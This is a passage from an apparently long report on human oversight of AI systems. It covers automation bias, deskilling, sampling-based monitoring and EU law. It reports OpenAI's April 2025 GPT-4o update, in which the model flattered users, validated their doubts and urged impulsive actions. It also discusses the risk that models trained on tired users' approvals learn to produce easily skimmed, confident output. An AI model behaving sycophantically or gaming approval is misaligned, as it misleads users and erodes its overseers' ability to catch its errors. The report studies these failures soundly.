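The most experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than the least experienced when the suggestions were correct, but more than twice as accurate when the suggestions were wrong. An office whose system is usually right could therefore conclude from its accuracy figures that experienced advisers aren't worth their salaries, although they would catch more errors when the system fails. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the X-rays that came with a wrong suggestion.

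Experts may also work differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions, so a manager who rewarded completed tasks would favour them. Experts more often divided the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but finished less.

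In other studies, expertise made little difference. Experience did not affect the results of the heart-sound study, and neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts, although a trial with 50 people could miss a moderate effect. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional readers of breast X-rays, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Readers who already find most of the difficult cancers have more correct detections that an aid could cause them to miss.

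The evidence is mixed on whether people resist the AI better when they make their own judgement first. Physicians who answered first did no better than the others. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent disagreed kept it 40% of the time, whereas participants overall went against the agent in only 14% of decisions. But nobody assigned the analysts to take a side, and those who did probably held stronger views to begin with, which would have made them harder to sway anyway.

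Visible errors are easier to catch only if people understand what they are seeing. In the earlier maze experiments, nobody in a small group accepted a wrong exit when the suggested route changed colour after passing through a wall. In the heart-sound study, mismatched sounds and pictures were also a sign of failure, but the physicians had to notice the mismatch, recognise it as a fault and then decide to distrust the recommendation. Nothing marked the wrong puzzle answers as wrong, though people could have caught them with a little arithmetic. The testers in Anthropic's planted-command study approved most of the plainly dangerous commands, which suggests that people can miss even obvious errors if they don't read the output.

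Pay and feedback produced the clearest improvement, doubling the share of wrong answers that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The same participants received both, so we can't tell which one caused the improvement. Shaw and Nave separately tested a limit of 30 seconds a puzzle, which made people less accurate but did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice. An adviser in version A may have plenty of time but still lack feedback, because the claimant's debt is discovered a year after the adviser approved the letter.

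## Keeping users able and willing to check

Learning of a mistake a year later does little to help an adviser catch the next one. The benefits office can't make debts come to light sooner, but it can change what advisers see before they approve a letter, how often they have to decide, and what they learn afterwards. Each of these changes meets only some of the requirements for reliable checking, and the user has to meet the rest.

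| Remedy | What it supplies | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | A judgement to compare with the AI's | Knowledge of the subject |
| Showing the exact passage the AI relied on | Independent evidence in less time | Enough knowledge to notice a missing rule |
| Marking uncertain statements | A guide to where to spend limited time | Evidence to settle the doubt |
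| Explaining the answer | A cheaper check, if the explanation exposes errors | Independent evidence |
| A second independent reader | Another person's knowledge and attention | Time, and the power to act on an objection |
| Fewer, better-timed approval requests | More time and attention for each request | Knowledge of what the action will do |
| Planted errors with feedback | Alertness, practice and a measured detection rate | Time, and evidence about real cases |

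No interface gives users all the knowledge they lack. A claimant can learn one rule from a passage of the benefit rules, but she still may not know which other rules apply to her. Yang and Ma say that prompts to stop and think rely on users recognising when they are outside their field. They propose instead giving the system a profile of what the user knows, so that it intervenes more where the user knows less. In their pilot, the system intervened on 1 of 30 computing questions for a user with a computing profile, and on all 30 for one with a literature profile. This shows that the system follows the profile, but not that its interventions help users catch errors.

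### Answering first

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they accept an AI answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Users who have already committed to an answer will notice if the AI's answer differs, which gives them a reason to look again.

In an early experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that three forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that follows its users' preferences would probably drop them.

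Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Answering before they saw the AI's answer didn't protect the physicians who classified heart sounds either.

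In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on a newer kind of output, the plan that an AI system shows before or alongside its work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained one deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

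People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. That was the only significant difference in over-reliance between any two groups. No group differed significantly from the control group, although the abstract says that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". With 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It is stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking a question is better than asking none. Participants also rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so asking advisers which design they prefer would be a poor way for the benefits office to choose between them.

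The time this adds depends on how much of an answer the office requires. If advisers had to write each letter themselves before seeing the draft, the system would save no time. A yes-or-no judgement on whether the claimant's payments will change might take a minute per letter, or about 17 hours a month for 1,000 letters. In version C, the claimant asked the chatbot because she didn't know the answer, so if she had to answer first, she would mostly be guessing.

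### Sources, explanations and marks of uncertainty

Showing users the relevant passage makes checking faster. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, giving people matching paragraphs instead of the whole article would save about 22 minutes over 100 claims, with little change in overall accuracy. But the passage shown can support a sentence in the letter while an exception two pages later overturns it. An office could reduce this risk by linking each passage to the full rule.

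Explanations help when they make an error visible, but can otherwise make a wrong answer more convincing. In a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, users relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. Breaking a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit also helped them verify it. For a benefits letter, a short calculation with the claimant's hours, wage and earnings limit would expose a wrong figure better than a paragraph on why the answer is sound.

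Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can themselves be wrong, and can anchor users to the answer they are supposed to question.

Marking uncertain statements could give users some of the information about reliability that Steyvers and colleagues found in the models' internal probabilities. But marking some statements can make the others look safe. If the office's software marked the 100 letters it selected in the earlier example, the other 900 would still contain nine serious errors, a rate of 1%. Using the earlier figures (a £2,000 debt and a 60% chance of catching the error), reading an unmarked letter saves £12 on average and costs about £3. The adviser should therefore still read it, but may well assume from the missing mark that there is no need. Marks also miss errors the system makes confidently, such as an outdated limit that appears throughout its training data.

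### A second reader

A second adviser can know something the first doesn't, or be paying attention when the first isn't. If the first adviser catches 18 of the 30 errors and the second independently catches 60% of the rest, the second stops about seven more, and each of those takes 11 hours of reading. A second reading would also raise the number of correct letters held back from 48 to about 95.

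The gain from a second adviser shrinks if both advisers find the same errors difficult. Suppose each catches 90% of 15 easy errors and 30% of 15 hard ones. Each still catches 60% overall, but the second now catches only four or five that the first missed, at about 17 hours each. The office would do better to choose a second adviser with different expertise, and to hide the first adviser's decision until the second has decided, because a reader who sees an approval has reason to assume the checking is already done.

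### Fewer requests and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues suggest three ways to spare a user's attention. Developers can specify in advance which actions an agent may take without approval, let software check anything that doesn't require judgement, and have the agent complete a logical unit of work before the user reviews the related changes together. Reviewing in batches suits work that the user can undo, but the agent should ask for separate approval before an irreversible deletion.

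Asking for approval less often won't be enough by itself, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers approved about five of every six planted commands. Each request also has to tell the user what the command will do and why it might be risky.

Planted errors, which airports already use in luggage screening, can measure how well advisers detect mistakes. They also make mistakes less rare and give advisers immediate feedback. In experiments by Wolfe's team, this combination helped people find rare targets but also led to more false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a deployer could give advisers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining.

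If the benefits office added 70 letters with planted errors to its 1,000, the share of letters with errors would rise from 3% to 9%, and reading the extra letters would take another six hours a month. An adviser with 60% detection would approve 28 of the planted letters, so the office would need a reliable way to stop these before they reached anyone. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to it. For example, advisers might learn to recognise the planted letters instead of looking for errors.

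Another objection, from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Revealing planted errors to advisers right after each decision should limit the loss of trust. Advisers would still have to suspect a planted error in every letter, which is partly the purpose.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. The argument concerns what happens to operators when a computer takes over most of their work:

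1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the parts that nobody knows how to automate.
2. Operators must now watch the system and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that deteriorate without use. Operators who once ran the plant well may have become inexperienced again.
4. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people develop by using it and seeing the results, and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build.
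5. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at the moment they have less.
6. Watching doesn't preserve these abilities, and people can't watch for rare faults for much longer than half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, even an alert operator can't verify those decisions in detail and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". That is too strong for systems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but it fits a benefits letter that an adviser can verify only by working through the whole case.

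Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. The suggested remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift, training on simulators, and systems that fail obviously. The argument applies imperfectly to version A, where a letter waits while the adviser looks up a forgotten rule. Version B, with its one-hour limit, is a better fit, as is an agent that has changed 40 files before the programmer notices a problem.

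The benefits office could copy the manual shift by having advisers write one letter in 20 without the system. If writing a letter takes 20 minutes and checking a draft takes 5, this would take an extra 12.5 hours a month. Advisers could then compare their 50 letters with the system's drafts. This would give them practice and give the office some independent evidence about the system's errors.

Bainbridge also worried about later generations, who would never have done the work by hand. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from deskilling, in which people lose an ability they already have. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes. A new adviser who learns the rules from the system's letters is at risk of both, and practice without the system won't help much unless someone who knows the rules corrects the adviser's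 work.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software for detecting polyps during colonoscopies. The software ran on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

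Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had got used to the software became less motivated and less focused without it.

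The design can't rule out other causes, because the two periods weren't randomly assigned and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Patients would be no better off in that case, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

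A secondary result of the study adds to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it, although chance could explain that difference. Deskilling might have cancelled out the software's benefit, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also lower detection both with and without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted the patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

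| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. For both groups, the plausible range for the before-to-after change excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, though the two studies measured different things. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss.

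The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would be of little help to the benefits office, which plans to keep its system. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is more relevant to the office. It found that detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may simply have improved over such a long period.

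The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling is a plausible risk that justifies some practice without AI, but the evidence doesn't yet show how large the risk is or how much practice would prevent it.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues take a stronger position, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Applying Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, they argue that as an agent does more, its user gets less practice, loses track of what it is doing and accepts its actions more readily, while the decisions left to the user become harder.

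Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge did not discuss. Developers often train models on users' reactions, and a tired user approves things that an alert one would question. If training counts those approvals as successes, the model may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less, and training on their approvals would strengthen this tendency in the next model. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

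Their proposals divide the work between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them:

- Developers should let users decide whether and when to see the AI's output, and require explicit verification before consequential steps. At high-stakes moments, the agent could ask what evidence would change the user's mind, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.
- Deployers should schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. They should also drop targets that reward volume, and watch for warning signs such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

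Breaks, rotation and audits don't depend on tired people noticing their own tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several mechanisms but don't report how many more errors their combination would catch.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the view that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They partly agree with another view, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can fix an overlong session or put a qualified person in the job.

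The last view is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned, meaning they more reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that models trained on human ratings inherit the raters' weaknesses. Still, Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than people did, so an organisation can reasonably move some checking from people to software without assuming that any model is perfectly aligned.

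The evidence for the stronger position is uneven. It includes developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people detect fewer errors after overseeing an agent for months. If people lose skill because they no longer do the task, the overseeing itself isn't the cause, and regular practice may be enough to prevent the loss.

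### Six changes to an interface

The three-month study by Faas and colleagues shows what can happen to willingness. The eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one described it as "like a chore". In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with other tutors
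- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a way to save conversations for later
- a way to send messages to students
- one update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback so far.

The tutors most valued the filter, which let them focus on conversations that interested them, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. However, all but one rated the work the same or worse at connecting them with other people, perhaps because the sharing page made them notice what was missing. The changes also didn't settle the tutors' doubts about whether their reviews mattered, which Faas and colleagues blame on the oversight arrangement, not the interface.

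The study had eight tutors, no control group and about three weeks on the new interface, so it can only suggest what might work elsewhere. It measured how the tutors experienced the work but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. A filter that makes reviewing more interesting could even lead tutors to skip dull conversations and miss any errors in them.

Some tutors enjoyed the work because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make the tutors' judgement depend on the system they were supposed to assess, which would be the start of mis-skilling.

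The tutors also lacked a standard of correctness. One realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another, and several wanted common guidance on how the assistant should behave. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it. But someone with authority over the course has to decide, for example, how large a hint the assistant may give without doing the exercise for the student.

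## Supervising many users at once

Users will accept some wrong outputs however well an organisation designs its interface. Premise 5 of the argument for lighter supervision is that a supervisor can see these errors in time for someone to correct them. A supervisor responsible for thousands of letters or conversations can't follow each one, so they depend on aggregate monitoring, which means supervising many uses at once through samples, statistics, complaints and alerts.

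| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of outputs | Errors that nobody has noticed, and roughly how common they are | Rare errors, and errors the reviewer can't recognise |
| User ratings | Answers that annoy users or obviously fail | Wrong answers that users like |
| Edits | The exact words that users correct | Errors that users leave in |
| Override rate | A sudden change in how often users reject outputs | Whether the rejected outputs were wrong |
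| Complaints | Faults that users can feel | Errors that users accept |
| Incident reports | Serious harm and how it came about | Harm that nobody connects with the system |

A claimant who is wrongly told that a part-time job won't affect her payments has no reason to complain until the debt arrives a year later, and she may well give the answer a thumbs-up. In version A, the adviser who approved the letter didn't edit or override anything. Of the six signals, only a sample of outputs can reveal this error before someone involved notices it.

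Edits are the most specific of the other signals. If five advisers replace the same earnings limit, the office has found an outdated rule. Version C has no edits, and the office seldom learns what the claimant did next. The provider may see conversations from many deployers but knows even less about how they turned out.

### Ratings and overrides

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall, as did those in which users seemed to have already adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance after sending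 a message it had drafted. The software sometimes misclassified conversations, but these mistakes are unlikely to explain a pattern that held in every domain the researchers examined.

A low override rate is ambiguous in a different way. If advisers reject 2% of letters, and all the rejected letters are wrong, the system may be wrong 2% of the time with advisers catching every error, or wrong 20% of the time with advisers catching a tenth of the errors. Planted errors help distinguish these cases by providing an estimate of the share of errors that advisers catch. In the earlier example, that share was between 42% and 75%, which would put the system's error rate between 2.7% and 4.8%.

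Advisers also reject some correct letters, and the office has to allow for that. If *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the override rate *r* is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, which gives

*e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

With an override rate of 6.65%, a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the error rate is 3%. If the false alarm rate is instead 4%, the error rate is almost 5%, so the office would need to measure false alarms carefully, using letters that a specialist has confirmed as correct. The office can't plant errors in version C, because that would mean giving real claimants wrong advice.

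The most direct way to interpret overrides is to read some of them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that advises clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. When Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from an early version, it found that clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice in many of them. A manager who only counted the ignored advice might have concluded that the clinicians were catching the software's mistakes.

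### Complaints that look like noise

Complaints work best when users can notice that something is wrong, and even then the supervisor may be slow to recognise a pattern. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company struggled to distinguish early complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late August. By then two more faults had appeared, so users' reports contradicted one another. A routine change on 29 August made the first fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

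Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, also slowed the investigation. Those rules protect users, but they make the supervisor rely more on users to notice and report faults.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse for different groups of users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the first change to 4 March and the reversal of the last to 20 April. One bug, which made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning, got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The company credited users who had sent specific, reproducible examples.

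Users may stop reporting problems if they think they are being ignored. Fortune (2026) found that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. These users were programmers, who can see when their code fails, but a claimant can't see the error in a well-written letter.

### How many letters to read

Suppose a specialist reads 100 random letters a month. If 3% of all letters contain a serious error, there is about a 5% chance (0.97^100) that the sample includes none of them. If a particular mistake occurs in only one letter in 1,000, the chance that the sample misses it in a given month is about 90%.

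| How often the error occurs | Chance that 100 random letters contain none | Letters to read for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | About 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | About 3,000 |

The specialist would have to read three months' letters in full to be fairly sure of seeing the rarest of these errors. Even a sample as large as the 1,084 answers that officials scored in one round of testing GOV.UK Chat would contain no example of a one-in-1,000 error about a third of the time.

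The table assumes that the specialist recognises every error. A specialist who catches only 60% of them has a 16% chance of finding none when 3% of letters are wrong. The office could plant errors in the audit pile to measure how many the specialist catches. The audit also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, because three errors in 100 letters are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the error rate doubled, one month's audit might not show it.

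Penda's team found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could assess. This is encouraging, but if 3% of the software's advice were unsafe, a review of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Clinicians used the early version in about 60% of visits, and Penda now has more than 1,000 visits a day. With that usage and volume, a 3% rate would mean about 18 cases of unsafe advice a day.

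A specialist can find more errors with the same effort by choosing letters deliberately. In the earlier example, software selected 100 letters that contained 21 of the month's 30 serious errors. Thirteen letters from that pile are about as likely to include a serious error as 100 random ones. If the office instead suspects a mistake about carers, who receive 40 of the month's letters, a specialist can read all 40 in less than half the time a random audit takes and find the mistake even if it is in only one of them.

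But a targeted sample finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for, and it can't show how common errors are overall. When OpenAI tested how its models handle signs of mental illness and emotional dependence, it built the tests around cases where existing models did poorly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The office therefore needs to check some randomly chosen letters as well.

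Software can scan every conversation, which makes rare problems easier to find. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000, so a person reading 100 at random would usually have seen none. Rarity also makes false alarms a problem. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers get about ten false alarms for every real case.

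### How many people an error reaches first

If the specialist reads a random tenth of the letters and recognises a recurring mistake on sight, the first example they read will on average be the tenth the office has sent, however common the mistake is. The specialist will find a mistake that occurs ten times a month after about a month, and one that occurs once a month after about ten months, but in both cases about ten people will have received it.

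Any delay in correcting the system then matters most for common mistakes. If confirming the problem and changing the system takes two months, the common mistake reaches another 20 people and the rare one another two. At a larger scale, if a chatbot gives a million answers a month and reviewers read 1,000 of them, a mistake will reach about 1,000 people before a reviewer first sees it.

Delay also affects how much each person loses. If the claimant's £2,000 debt builds up evenly over a year, a correction after two months limits it to about £333. But the office has to send that correction, because after-the-fact review by itself changes only future outputs. In versions A and B, the office can search its old letters for the same mistake and write to everyone who received it. In version C, it may not know who received it. If the mistake led someone to miss a final deadline, a correction may not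 help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains in more detail how the fault reached users.

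In training, OpenAI scores its models' responses on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's guidelines. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

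Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test messages, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Those users liked it, but some of the expert testers who spend time with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged it. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

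Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said this team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

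The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some users complained at once about the chatbot's absurd flattery. One asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

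Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including sycophancy and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testers' judgement more weight, add a test for sycophancy, let some volunteers try models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

By August 2025, OpenAI was also measuring sycophancy separately from users' approval. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI did not say how common it was with GPT-4o.

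On-the-loop supervision arguably worked for the April update, since users noticed the sudden jump in flattery and OpenAI withdrew the update within five days of starting the rollout. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was itself too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. OpenAI made this milder version the default again because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding, and didn't replace it with a less validating model until August.

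In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as nobody else had. These were the most worrying messages, but they did not look like complaints. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The company's monitoring was not designed to find such cases, although they don't show how much of the harm sycophancy caused.

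Such cases are rare as a share of users. OpenAI's safety team later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reviewer would need to check about 4,300 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

### Why the users' approval was not oversight

Each user of the April update could judge only their own conversation. Someone who was told that their business idea had potential might reasonably have been pleased, but could not see that the chatbot was encouraging almost everyone. The fault was a pattern across conversations, and it didn't show up in the A/B tests because they reduced those conversations to ratings and usage figures.

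OpenAI had also used the same kind of approval to train the model and to test it. If training rewards answers that users like, a test of whether users like them will tend to confirm that the training worked. More testers would have made the measurement more precise but no less biased, because people share a preference for being agreed with. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that validated them.

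The benefits office could make the same mistake in version C. Claimants would probably rate the wrong answer, "your job won't affect your payments", above the correct one, "you will lose £200 a month". If the office tuned its chatbot on those ratings, it could give the wrong answer more often while satisfaction rose.

Users also could not correct the system. They could ignore an answer, complain or leave, but only OpenAI could withdraw the update. Although hundreds of millions of people could make sensible decisions about their own conversations, together they did not act as a human overseer in Baum and Laux's sense, who is prepared for the task and able to intervene.

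### Separate people for cases, patterns and rules

*Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, systemic oversight means looking for patterns and changing the system or how people use it, and compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, an adviser could correct letters, an analyst could look for repeated mistakes in sampled letters and advisers' edits, and a compliance officer could check that the office contacts claimants who received wrong advice. An adviser who sees a problem they can't fix would pass it to the analyst.

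The paper that introduced this framework applies it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's duties showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The exercise tested whether the framework helps people plan oversight, not whether layers of oversight prevent harm.

Banks argues that oversight also depends on relationships between the people involved, and that AI systems may make professionals less likely to consult their colleagues. If so, the benefits office could lose an informal way of finding recurring mistakes. If three advisers each see one odd letter about carers, nobody will recognise the pattern unless the advisers talk to one another or an analyst sees all three letters.

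Penda offers some of the best evidence from practice. Its clinicians make every decision about patients, while a quality team supervises the software. After reviewing the early version, the team had the software redesigned to check each visit automatically and interrupt only for serious concerns. When testing showed too many alerts about missing details in patients' histories, Penda raised the threshold. Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits with and without the new version. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, and the effect grew after Penda began encouraging its use.

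This suggests that supervising the pattern of use can make a tool more valuable. But the study compared clinicians with and without the software, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the quality team's supervision. Several of its authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the software uses.

Patient safety reports showed no case in which the software's advice had actively caused harm, and the groups did not differ significantly in whether patients said they felt better. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a later trial in which decisions improved but short-term outcomes did not change significantly. A supervisor who watched only outcomes could have missed the improvement, and might miss a decline of the same size.

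In April 2025, OpenAI had users judging conversations, product staff comparing statistics, and expert testers judging the model's overall behaviour. The testers noticed the problem, but the arrangement failed because OpenAI launched the model despite their doubts. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block future launches. This addresses the weakness directly, but leaves the decision with a company that profits when people use the product more. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

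## What the law asks of the person who checks

OpenAI made those promises voluntarily. The EU's AI Act makes a capable checker a legal requirement. The EU's data protection law, an American rule on clinical software and California's privacy regulations instead let a system escape stricter rules if it has a capable checker. This gives organisations a reason to present a weak check as a real one.

### Decisions that nobody really makes

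Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A refused loan is the usual example. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with safeguards, or when the person consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

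Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines first issued in 2017 that an organization cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. The guidelines are not binding law, and Laux and Ruschemeier still find the required level of involvement unclear. They also consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

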